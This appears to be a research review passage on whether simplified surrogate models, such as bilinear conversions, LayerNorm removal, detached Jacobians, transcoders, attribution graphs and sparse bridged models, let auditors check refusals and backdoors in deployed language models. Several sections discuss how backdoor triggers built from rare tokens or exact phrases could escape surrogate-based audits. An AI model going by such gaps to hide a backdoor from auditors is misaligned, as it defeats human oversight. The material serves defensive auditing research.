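The auditor's surrogate keeps the original weights but removes Swish. No experiment described in this section tests that surrogate, and none measures refusals or backdoors in any simplified model. The closest test is in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* by Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), who changed the gates of small trained models (9 million and 30 million parameters) only at evaluation. Swish's output nearly equals its input when the input is large and positive, and they capped, weakened or removed this part of the curve. Capping it raised the loss (the average negative log-probability per token) by 0.03 in the smaller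 models and 0.12 in the larger ones. Removing it raised the loss by 0.40 in the smaller models and 0.96 in the larger ones, which multiplies the larger models' perplexity by about 2.6.

Deleting Swish mainly affects units whose input g is small or negative. Swish multiplies g by sigmoid(g), which is about 0.71 at g = 0.88 and lower for every smaller g. In the 30-million-parameter models, only 5% of gate inputs were above 0.88, so deleting Swish would make the unit's output at least 1.4 times as large for the other 95%. This calculation covers single units and doesn't predict what text the model would write, but a network is unlikely to work as before when nearly all of its gated units change that much.

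Ge and colleagues also trained models from scratch with a different gate, whose output falls back towards zero for large inputs of either sign. Their losses were within about 0.1% of the SwiGLU models', slightly lower at the smaller size and slightly higher at the larger one. So a network can learn to do without the part of Swish that handles large positive inputs, but weights trained with that part depend on it. The two kinds of model also used their gates differently, which comparing losses alone would not reveal. At 30 million parameters, gate inputs above 0.88 accounted for 55% of the gated units' squared output with SwiGLU, but only 9% with the other gate.

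Another experiment gives the simplified network a better chance than just deleting the activation functions would. The MLPs in older models such as GPT-2 have no gate, only one matrix, an activation function and a second matrix, so deleting the activation function collapses the two matrices into one. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) ran 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through each model and fitted the linear map that best reproduced each MLP's output, instead of using the collapsed matrix.

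Replacing one MLP this way often raised perplexity only slightly. In GPT-2 Large, no single replacement raised it by more than 3.7%. But in Pythia-2.8B, replacing the first layer's MLP raised perplexity by 513%, while the smallest increase from replacing any one layer's MLP was 1.9%. The increases also accumulated across layers. Replacing 12 of GPT-2 Medium's 24 MLPs at once raised perplexity by 246%.

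The fitted maps did worse on unfamiliar text. Replacing four middle layers of GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity by 17.9% on Wikipedia articles and by 36.7% on passages of fiction. After further training on Wikipedia text, perplexity was 10.2% lower than the original model's on Wikipedia but 38.6% higher on fiction. Balogh attributes the fiction result to specialization on Wikipedia-style text. That may be part of the explanation, but most of the increase was present before the extra training.

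Replacing the MLP in layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium with a linear map added only 0.003 to the loss at the median token, but at least 0.45 on the worst 5% of tokens. Balogh listed 221 tokens that seemed to need the nonlinear MLP in one set of Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that also appeared in a second set, only 47 still seemed to need it, and a token's extra loss in one set was almost uncorrelated with its extra loss in the other. Whether a token needed the full MLP depended on its context, so an auditor can't list the risky tokens in advance and trust the linear replacement on all the others.

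Polynomials can fit an MLP more closely than linear maps can, but they may fit a finished model less well than an early checkpoint. Belrose and Rigg fitted linear and quadratic approximations at successive points in training and found that the networks started out simple and became more complex.

### Networks without an activation function

A network that never had the activation function, or that has learned to work without it, avoids the damage. It also lets researchers read much of a layer's computation directly from the weights. Pearce and colleagues do this by choosing one direction in the layer's output, such as the direction that favours the digit 5 in an image classifier. The layer's contribution in that direction is a quadratic function of the input, which linear algebra can rewrite as a sum of squares:

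output = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Each eigenvector v is a pattern that the layer compares with its input x, and the eigenvalue λ in front of it gives the strength and sign of that pattern's effect. The terms don't interact, so researchers can inspect each pattern separately. Often a few patterns produce most of the total effect.

For example, suppose that x₁ is 1 when the current word is a negation such as "not", that x₂ is 1 when the text leans towards negative words such as "bad", and that the output is 2x₁x₂. The sum of squares is then

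2x₁x₂ = ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½(x₁ − x₂)².

If only one of the two is present, the squares cancel. If both are present, the first term is 2 and the second is 0, so the layer responds only to the combination.

Pearce and colleagues found a circuit of this shape in a bilinear language model with about 33 million parameters, which they had trained on short, simple stories. When a negation appears in a context that favours negative words, the circuit shifts the prediction towards positive ones. Its two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, as in the example. The terms for these two eigenvalues had a correlation of 0.66 with the activity of the feature the circuit computes, and 0.76 when the feature was active. The researchers chose this circuit because it was a clear case.

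The method requires a set of meaningful output directions. In language models, these came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break activations into more readable features. The quality of the autoencoder greatly affected how well the weights explained the features. When Pearce and colleagues trained it for 16 times as long, the average correlation between features and their two-term summaries rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error, the usual measure of quality, fell only from 0.17 to 0.15.

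In their image experiments, they directly checked a finding from the weights. Without running a digit classifier, they used its eigenvectors to construct patterns that should make it misread images. Adding these patterns to real images lowered the classifier's accuracy much more than adding scrambled versions did.

These findings concern the bilinear network that the researchers analysed, as one of their tests illustrates. An interpretability competition had challenged people to find the hidden rule by which an image classifier labelled digits. The rule depended on how similar an image was to a particular picture of a "1" or to its negative. Pearce and colleagues could not apply their method to the competition's network, so they trained a bilinear network on the same task. A single large eigenvector revealed the rule and how the new network solved the task, but not how the competition's network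 solved it.

#### Converting an existing model

Fine-tuning can start from a deployed model's own weights. Pearce and colleagues write the activation function as g × sigmoid(βg). At β = 1 the function is the ordinary Swish, and at β = 0 it is a straight line. Gradually lowering β during fine-tuning gives the weights time to adapt.

| g | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.93 | 3.52 | 2 |
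| −4 | −0.07 | −0.48 | −2 |

The end point, g/2, is the same as deleting Swish and halving W₂, so the weights still have to adapt.

The researchers applied this to TinyLlama-1.1B, a language model with SwiGLU layers. They lowered β to zero over 120 million tokens of web text, then trained for another 280 million. The run used one GPU and about 0.013% as many tokens as the model's original training. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a control given the same extra training with Swish in place, or about 5% higher perplexity. The gap was still shrinking when training ended, and they had tried only one schedule.

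This takes little enough compute that an auditor could plausibly do it with a larger model. However, the experiment measured only loss, so it doesn't show whether the converted model refuses the same requests as the original or reaches its answers in the same way. Backdoors are especially hard to check for with this method, because if the trigger never occurs in the fine-tuning text, the training does nothing to preserve the backdoor. If the auditor then finds no backdoor in the bilinear version, the original may never have had one, or the conversion may have removed it.

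#### How similar are the two architectures?

Bilinear networks would be more informative about deployed ones if developers could train them to similar performance. When Shazeer trained several kinds of gated layer from scratch, SwiGLU and a close relative did best. Pearce and colleagues found that six-layer models with SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes through the data to reach a bilinear model's loss, but that the difference almost disappeared with equal training time.

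In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs made a larger comparison that also covered bilinear attention, which replaces the softmax with a product of two score patterns. Riggs trained four models of about 500 million parameters on web text, one for each combination of gated layer (SwiGLU or bilinear) and attention (softmax or bilinear), and compared how much data they needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Replacing SwiGLU with bilinear layers made almost no difference. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more data, mostly because of its attention.

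Riggs's own estimate of the change in performance is less precise, ranging from 15% worse to 10% better. The models with bilinear attention had about 10% more parameters, and the comparison assumed every model took the same time per training step. In earlier runs with models the size of the smallest GPT-2, the bilinear variants did much worse. Riggs suspects this was because other people had tuned the training settings for softmax attention at that size.

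There is also a mathematical reason to expect SwiGLU and bilinear layers to be similar. Riggs treats SwiGLU as a bilinear layer with a gate added. Each SwiGLU unit computes the same product as a bilinear unit, then multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1. The two units therefore always have the same sign for the same input and weights, and both can push the output in either direction. A unit in an ordinary MLP with ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, can push in only one. It is therefore reasonable to look for structures like the negation circuit in SwiGLU models, but the same weights won't necessarily work in both architectures, as the one-neuron example showed.

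The case is weaker for attention. Riggs points out that softmax attention can represent a wider range of patterns than bilinear attention. Even the fully bilinear models normalized their queries and keys, a step that the algebra of these networks doesn't cover. The number of polynomial terms also grows exponentially with the number of layers, so a network can have an exact algebraic description that nobody can read. Riggs leans towards thinking that researchers will fully explain such networks, but calls this debatable.

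One of Riggs's proposals is for developers to train smaller bilinear networks for particular tasks and deploy those. This would avoid the transfer problem because auditors would study the same network that processes users' requests.

### Replacing LayerNorm with a constant

Normalization is hard to analyse for a different reason. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, works like RMSNorm but also subtracts the average of a vector's entries, so it divides by their standard deviation. Each component of the network affects the standard deviation, so the division means that each component can change how strongly every other component's output counts.

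Researchers often freeze the standard deviation to simplify analysis. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained models to work with a frozen value. They replaced each standard deviation with a constant, its average over a batch of text. Doing this everywhere at once broke the models beyond repair, so the researchers replaced one normalization step at a time and fine-tuned the model after each replacement, with an extra penalty that kept the size of the vectors steady. This worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, up to the 1.5-billion-parameter XL, and took 300 to 800 training steps.

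On held-out web text similar to the training data, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had a loss of 2.505. A control with the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning had a loss of 2.480, so removing LayerNorm raised the loss by about 0.025. But on The Pile, a broader collection of text, the average loss rose from 2.44 in the original model to 130.2. The median rose only from 1.01 to 1.09, so a very small share of the text caused nearly all of the increase. When Baroni and colleagues excluded sequences with tokens that never occurred in the web text, such as certain control characters, the average fell to 2.40, close to the original model's 2.37.

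These rare inputs matter to an auditor because a backdoor's trigger could easily be made of such tokens.

#### What became easier to explain

Direct logit attribution, a common method of analysis, becomes exact in a model without LayerNorm. The method passes the output of a component, such as an attention head, through the model's last step with LayerNorm's scaling factor frozen, and so estimates how much the component adds to a token's logit.

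Suppose the final vector is (3, 4), and normalization divides it by its length, 5, to give the logits of two tokens, 0.6 and 0.8. One head contributed (3, 0) to that vector. With the scaling factor frozen at 5, the head appears to add 0.6 to the first logit and nothing to the second. But without the head, the vector would be (0, 4), its length would be 4, and the second logit would be 1. The head therefore lowers the second logit by 0.2, which the frozen calculation leaves out.

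Baroni and colleagues found that this method's average error in the original GPT-2 Small was 49% of the average true effect. This directly tests transfer between passes with identical weights, and transfer was poor even though the method froze only the last normalization step. The error was zero in the fine-tuned version without LayerNorm, but those exact results describe the fine-tuned model. To apply them to the original, a researcher would still have to show that the corresponding heads do the same thing there.

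Removing LayerNorm did not improve another method, attribution patching, which uses derivatives to predict the effect of copying an activation from one prompt into another. On 480 prompts that asked the model to work out which of two people a sentence referred to, the method was about as inaccurate without LayerNorm as with it. Many people had blamed LayerNorm for the method's errors, but Baroni and colleagues conclude that other nonlinearities are probably responsible. Removing one nonlinearity therefore doesn't guarantee that the remaining network is close to linear.

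#### What changed inside

Some mechanisms did not survive the removal of LayerNorm. Earlier research had identified "confidence neurons", which help a model control how certain its predictions are. They add nearly the same amount to every logit, which by itself barely changes the probabilities, so they work through LayerNorm's scaling factor. When Baroni and colleagues fixed three of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium at their average activations, the loss changed noticeably in the original model but not at all in the version without LayerNorm. That version also made overconfident predictions.

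Removing LayerNorm also shortened the vector of each text's first token. In the models with LayerNorm, it grew to a length of about 3,600, nearly ten times that of other tokens' vectors. In the models without LayerNorm, it stayed between about 300 and 500. The share of attention heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell from 55.3% to 45.3%.

A researcher who studied only the simplified model would therefore conclude that the confidence neurons do nothing, which is false of the original. The researcher could also find mechanisms that the original lacks, because fine-tuning can create them. Baroni and colleagues leave tests of whole circuits to future work. They also could not test refusal, because developers had not trained GPT-2 models to decline harmful requests.

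It is also unclear whether removing normalization would work on current models. GPT-2's MLPs have a single branch, so doubling a large input roughly doubles the output. A gated layer multiplies two branches together, so doubling its input can quadruple the output. Normalization limits this growth, so models with gated layers may depend on it more.

### A linear map for a single prompt

Fine-tuning changes the weights, but it's possible to get an exactly linear computation without changing them. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) uses the fact that each step of a transformer multiplies its input by something that depends on that input. In Swish the multiplier is sigmoid(g), in attention it is the softmax output, and in normalization it is one over the vector's typical size. Golden runs the model on a prompt and then holds all these multipliers at the values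 they took, which makes the remaining computation linear.

The result is one matrix for each input token:

y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + J_k x_k,

where the x's are the vectors for the prompt's tokens and y is the vector from which the model predicts the next token. Golden obtains the matrices by computing derivatives while the software treats the multipliers as constants, or "detaches" them, hence the name detached Jacobian. (A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives.) The method needs no training, and Golden applied it to models with up to 14 billion parameters. The linear map reproduced the original output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³.

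This accuracy confirms that the calculation is correct, but it doesn't test a prediction. The multipliers came from running the full model on the same prompt, so the map has to give the same answer. Transfer depends on how the map behaves when the prompt changes.

The one-number layer from earlier, with W = 2 and V = 3, shows the problem. At an input of 1, the gate's value is Swish(2), or about 1.76. Freezing the gate at that value turns the layer into the linear function 1.76 × 3x, or about 5.28x.

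| Input | Gated layer | Map frozen at input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.28 | 5.28 |
| 2 | 23.57 | 10.57 |
| −1 | 0.72 | −5.28 |

If the input is −1 when a trigger phrase is present, a map computed without the phrase gets even the sign of the triggered output wrong. An auditor could reproduce that output exactly by computing the map with the phrase present, but would have to know the phrase first.

Golden states that the map is accurate only at the exact input that produced it, and that the correct map a short distance away would be very different. Researchers must therefore compute a new map for every prompt, which took about 10 seconds for eight tokens in a model with 3 billion parameters.

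Within that limit, the map can show a lot about one prediction. Given the words "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". The strongest input directions in its linear map corresponded to words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the strongest output directions to possible next words such as "most" and "first". If an auditor finds a prompt that makes the deployed model misbehave, this kind of analysis could help explain the output, because the weights and the output are those of the deployed model. But it doesn't explain how the multipliers got their values. If a trigger works by redirecting attention, the map contains the redirected attention shares but not the computation that redirected them.

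Golden also tried using a map from one prompt to influence the model's response to another. The map came from a middle layer while the model processed "The Golden Gate", and Golden blended the map's output into the same layer's activations for an unrelated prompt. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge. In pilot examples, two other models also mentioned the bridge, although one invented a Broadway show about it. These examples suggest that a map captures something about its prompt's subject, but they do not show that it can predict the model's response to a new prompt.

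### Predicting how an intervention spreads

A surrogate doesn't have to reproduce the whole output to answer a narrow enough question. In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) ask how much a small change to the activations at one layer affects the final layer. This matters for activation steering, which adds a vector to the activations to make a concept such as toxicity more or less prominent. Operators often choose where to add the vector by trying many layers.

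To build the surrogate, Nettasinghe and Joseph first estimate a concept direction at each layer. For toxicity, this is the difference between the average activations on toxic and non-toxic texts. They then run the model on a prompt, hold every token's activations fixed except the last token's, and measure how small changes to the last token's vector pass from each layer to the next. Finally, they compress this vector, which has 1,280 entries in GPT-2 Large, to 32 numbers. One measures the vector along the concept direction, and the other 31 cover the directions into which a change along it tends to spread.

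In this compressed form, each layer is a small matrix. Multiplying the matrices predicts each layer's gain, which is how much a unit of steering at that layer moves the final concept score. To check the predictions, Nettasinghe and Joseph added small amounts of the concept direction at each layer of the full model and measured the final score. They used ten sets of texts, including toxic comments, hate speech and film reviews, and tested on prompts they had not used to build the surrogate.

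| Model | Average rank correlation | Average linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.995 | 0.997 |

The fit improved with model size, and in the largest of the three models the predicted and measured gains were almost perfectly correlated across layers. But three models from one family are weak evidence for a general rule about scale, and the trend did not hold for every set of texts. The correlations also measure only the pattern across layers, so they would still be 1 if every predicted gain were half the true one.

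The pattern is enough to plan an intervention. Suppose two layers have gains of 3 and 1, and the aim is to raise the final score by 1. Nettasinghe and Joseph measure the "energy" of a plan as the sum of the squared amounts added. Adding 0.3 at the first layer and 0.1 at the second reaches the target, since 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1, and uses 0.1 units of energy. Adding 0.25 at both layers uses 0.125, and steering only at the second layer uses 1. The plan that uses the least energy always adds amounts in proportion to the gains.

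Nettasinghe and Joseph computed such plans from the surrogate and tried them in the full GPT-2 Large. For every set of texts and every target, the planned intervention needed the least energy or tied for it. Equal steering at all layers typically needed two to five times as much, and steering only at the last layer often needed at least ten times as much. This is evidence of transfer because the surrogate and the full model have the same weights, and plans from a wrong surrogate would have done worse than the simpler ones when tested in the full model.

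The surrogate supplied only the proportions between layers. The researchers found the overall strength by testing the full model until it reached the target. They say this kind of validation is essential because the surrogate holds only near the prompts used to build it. The targets were small shifts in a score that measures the final activation along the concept direction. Moving a toxicity score by the planned amount doesn't necessarily make the text less toxic, so an operator who wanted to use such a plan as a safety measure would also have to check what the model writes.

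## Experiments with simplified or trained replacement parts

The rule for deleting Swish doesn't depend on data, but many surrogates have some parts that researchers fit to the original network's activations on sample text. Such a surrogate can be much easier to interpret than the original and still match it closely on similar text. For safety findings, it also matters whether the match holds out of distribution and whether the surrogate reaches its outputs through the same internal steps.

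### Simplified attention in small transformers

This line of work began with *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024), which showed that a simplified model can match the original almost perfectly on familiar inputs and still diverge from it on new ones.

They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, a kind of task Wen and colleagues also used. The training strings had 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep. To predict the type of the next closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The trained models did this roughly as a human programmer might. The first layer worked out the nesting depth at each position, and the second attended to the latest open bracket at the current depth.

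Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer's attention in three ways. First, they used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the directions along which the keys and queries vary most, and kept only the strongest few. Second, they used clustering to replace each key and query with the nearest of a fixed set of typical vectors. Both methods used activations from 1,000 training strings. Third, they used one-hot attention, which gives all of a token's attention to the highest-scoring key and so needs no data. All three methods leave the trained weights unchanged, so the results are nearly direct evidence about running the same weights in two ways.

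| Test strings | Original model's accuracy | SVD with four dimensions | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bracket patterns | 100% | Nearly 100% agreement with the original | Close match |
| New bracket patterns | Nearly 100% | Clearly lower agreement | Close match |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% | Clearly lower agreement | Slightly more accurate than the original |

An SVD surrogate with eight dimensions often failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original model succeeded, while a surrogate with one-hot attention did better than the original on deeply nested strings. If the skill were a dangerous one, an auditor would underestimate it using the SVD surrogate and overestimate it using the one-hot surrogate. The one-hot result also shows that a simplification can fail out of distribution even if it wasn't fitted to data.

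The SVD failures probably come from how the models represented depth. One of the strongest patterns in the keys and queries was whether the depth was odd or even. As a simplified example, suppose a key consists of two numbers. The first is 3 at odd depths and −3 at even depths, and the second is a tenth of the depth. Over depths 1 to 10, the first number accounts for about 99% of the variance, but keeping only that number makes depths 2 and 4 look identical. This may do little harm on easy strings, where few open brackets compete for attention, but a lot of harm on harder ones.

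Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied data might narrow the gap. But a feature that matters for new inputs can account for little of the variance, and SVD would then discard it even if the data included it.

They found a similar gap in slightly larger models, with four layers of four attention heads each, trained to predict the next character in Java code. They simplified one head at a time and counted only characters that the original model predicted correctly. The simplified model consistently agreed with the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Agreement was not noticeably lower on Java code nested more deeply than the training code, perhaps because the surrounding code often gives other clues about which bracket comes next.

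The gap was small for whitespace and keywords, and larger for closing brackets and for names that appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the unfamiliar languages. This head appeared to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came after it. Friedman and colleagues suggest that gaps are larger when a prediction depends on using one specific feature precisely. A backdoor that responds to an exact phrase would fit that description, but they did not test one.

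The models were small, and each experiment simplified only one component. Friedman and colleagues expect that simplifying a whole circuit at once might cause larger errors.

### Replacing the MLPs with readable features

To study larger models, researchers often replace the MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder is a wide network that learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input while using only a few of its own units at a time. These units are called features, and ideally each one corresponds to a concept a person can recognize. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to trace how features affect one another in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*.

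In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a version called a cross-layer transcoder. A feature in layer 3, for example, takes its input from the residual stream at layer 3 and can contribute to the outputs of the MLPs in layer 3 and every later layer. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction of all the MLP outputs and penalizes active features. The largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on a typical token, and its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

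The resulting replacement model keeps the original attention layers but replaces each MLP's output with the transcoder's. In the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same top token as the original in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may well be higher. The mismatch is partly due to errors that build up across layers. Each layer of the transcoder learned from the original model's activations, but in the replacement model it receives activations that earlier errors have already distorted.

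#### Matching one prompt exactly

To study a single prompt closely, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They freeze the attention shares and normalization factors at their values on that prompt, as in the detached Jacobian. At every layer and token, they also add an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's reconstruction.

Suppose that, along one direction, an MLP outputs 10 and the transcoder's features add up to 8.5. The error term is then 1.5, so the total is again exactly right by construction. On another prompt, the MLP might output 4 while the features add up to 6. The correct error term would then be −2, and reusing 1.5 would make the result worse.

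The researchers use the local model to draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. These graphs have two gaps that matter for safety work. The first is that, because attention is frozen, a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. For example, when the model correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model had identified B as the correct option.

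The error terms are also unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt that asked, in scrambled spelling, for malware. The model refused, but nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal-related features. They note that the transcoder was likely to reconstruct this prompt badly because it was unlike typical text. Attackers often use prompts of this kind.

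### Testing the graphs on the original model

An attribution graph describes the surrogate, but researchers can test its predictions on the original model. If the graph shows that one feature drives another, suppressing the first in the original model should weaken the second.

Ameisen and colleagues did this for the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph showed separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the answer. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the features for a sum ending in 5 weakened, while those for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, with the tens digit right and the last digit wrong, as the graph would suggest.

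The researchers also ran a more systematic test on 20 prompts, suppressing every feature in each graph and measuring the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect averaged 0.72. This is good evidence that the graphs capture something about the original model, but the test has two limits. First, the researchers kept attention frozen in the original model too, so the test leaves out any effect that works by changing attention. Second, direct effects between features are almost certain to match because both computations pass them through the same fixed weights, so only the indirect effects, in which one feature changes a second and the second changes a third, really test the graph.

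To compare indirect effects, the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model. The resulting shifts in activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and the match got steadily worse with each further layer. The sizes of the shifts diverged much more than their directions. Larger transcoders matched the sizes less well and the directions slightly less well, even though they reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately.

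The researchers also found that switching features off was often not enough to change an answer, so they had to push the features well below zero. They suspect the features capture only part of each mechanism. An auditor could therefore use a graph to find a short chain of features behind a refusal and then test that chain on the deployed model, but the evidence that a graph fully explains the refusal is much weaker.

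### The same outputs by different steps

A surrogate can reconstruct every layer's output and still compute it differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, constructs a simple example. The original network outputs the absolute value of each number in its input, using two units per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these units. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature for that input, although the original network processes it like any other. The penalty on active features encourages this, because one memorized feature can replace three ordinary ones.

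Suppose the memorized feature adds the first three inputs, subtracts 2, and writes the result to all three outputs, and that no other feature is active.

| First three inputs | Original output | Output of the memorized feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1.1, 1, 1 | 1.1, 1, 1 | 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 |

The original and the surrogate give identical outputs on the repeated input, but a small change to one input number affects only one output in the original and all three in the surrogate. Their Jacobians (matrices of derivatives) capture this difference, since the original's has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the surrogate's is all ones.

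Olah therefore added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians. These differences can be estimated from the Jacobians' effects on random vectors, which takes less compute than calculating both matrices in full. The penalty removed the memorized feature, though some of the other features remained slightly off. The penalty can also be gamed by features that have large weights but are barely active. A perfect match may not be desirable in a real model, where one unit often helps represent several unrelated concepts, because the model's Jacobian then includes small effects unrelated to the concept being studied.

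#### Skipping a step

Cross-layer transcoders can make a different kind of mistake. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) demonstrates it in a network with hand-set weights. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer tests each pair. Its second layer has a single unit that combines the results, and the network can't give an answer without that unit.

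A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly, but never activated any of its second-layer features. Instead, its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and supplied the second layer's output directly. Findings about outputs would transfer from the transcoder to the network on every valid input, but it would be wrong to conclude from the transcoder that the network solves the problem in one step.

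Lange and colleagues argue that the training objective favours such shortcuts. It penalises each active feature, but the penalty grows little when a feature that is already active also contributes to another layer. Suppose the penalty is proportional to the length of a feature's output vector. Two features that each write a vector of length 1 incur a total penalty of 2 units. One feature that writes both vectors incurs only √2 units, or about 1.41, because the penalty is calculated on the two vectors joined into one longer vector.

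Their evidence from real language models is indirect. A cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders for each layer had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers. Shortcuts would produce these patterns, but nobody knows the true circuits in these models.

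One reader replied that unfaithful circuits matter only if they lead to wrong predictions out of distribution, and suggested testing the toy network on inputs other than 1 and −1. Lange and colleagues answered that two multiplication methods can differ even if they give the same product for every pair of numbers. An auditor making a claim about refusal rates only needs a surrogate that predicts them correctly. But if the auditor wants to know whether a model's stated reasoning reflects its actual computation, a surrogate that skips intermediate steps could give the wrong answer even if its outputs are always right.

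#### Comparing transcoders with the original units

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) used Jacobians to check transcoders for real language models. It defines Jacobian alignment as the cosine similarity between two Jacobians, each flattened into a vector. In Olah's example, the alignment for just the first three inputs and outputs would be 3/(√3 × 3), or about 0.58, even though the outputs are identical.

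In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the alignment between a transcoder's Jacobian and that of the MLP it replaced was only about 0.3. Even with the best rescaling, the transcoder's Jacobian would leave about 91% of the MLP's unexplained, measured by squared size. Some of the unexplained part may be small effects of the kind Olah thinks a surrogate should leave out, so an alignment of 1 is not necessarily the right target.

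Almost all of the small amount of agreement came from features that closely matched a single neuron of the original MLP. These features alone also had an alignment of about 0.3, while all the other features together had about 0.05. Across 13 public transcoders, the neuron-like features were usually a minority, but they often accounted for more than half of the activity in late layers.

The other features also depended heavily on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. Each had a million features, but only about 22,000 closely matched between the two. A researcher who finds a feature that seems to represent deception should therefore check whether it reappears in a retrained transcoder.

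An alternative surrogate keeps the original MLP but sets all except its most active neurons to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, this alone gave poor predictions. Adding a trained linear map to each layer's output brought the KL divergence from the original model below the transcoders', as it did in other models. But the transcoders still reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately. Some of what they reconstruct evidently has little effect on the model's predictions, so a lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a better replacement model.

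Transcoders could be more useful than single neurons for recognizing a trigger phrase. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested transcoders on 1,500 two-word phrases and found a feature that responded to the right phrase in about 76% of cases, compared with almost none for single neurons. This doesn't show that the original model represents the phrase in the same way.

The study covered only base models, which have had no training to act as assistants, so it did not examine refusal. It focused on per-layer transcoders and made only a preliminary check of two cross-layer ones. In those two, the features that contributed most to later layers tended to match the original neurons least, which is consistent with the shortcuts that Lange and colleagues describe. Jacobian alignment covers only very small changes around the tested inputs, so a high score would not rule out different behaviour on distant inputs.

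### Training surrogates to be interchangeable with the original

Another way to keep a surrogate close to the original is to require that a forward pass begun in either one can continue in the other. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to connect ordinary transformers to ones that are much easier to interpret.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections. Across 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits responsible were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") models with the same loss. The circuit that decides whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark had only 12 nodes and 9 connections.

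One circuit in a sparse model suggested an attack that also worked on dense models. To decide whether a list was nested, the sparse model averaged a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this signal and cause the model to treat a nested list as if it were not nested. The sparse model made this mistake, and so did similarly capable dense models, which could be tested with just a suitable prompt.

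Most findings about mechanisms are harder to carry over, because the two models share no weights. Gao and colleagues therefore also trained sparse models together with "bridges" to an existing dense model. Before each attention layer and MLP, one bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another does the reverse. Training includes hybrid forward passes that start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and it penalizes differences between their output and the dense model's. If the two models did very different things in the early layers, switching between them there would tend to produce the wrong output.

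A four-layer model has four attention layers and four MLPs, so there are 256 ways to choose which of these eight parts come from the sparse model. Gao and colleagues trained only on passes that switch between the sparse and dense models once. They then tested whether changes to the sparse model carried over to the dense one. In a prompt with a double-quoted string, they changed one of the sparse model's signals to the value it would have for a single-quoted string, and used the bridge to translate the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply.

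In a second test, the researchers changed a signal that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker. The results are encouraging because the researchers measured the effects in the dense model itself, but they ran only two tests, with signals they had picked by hand.

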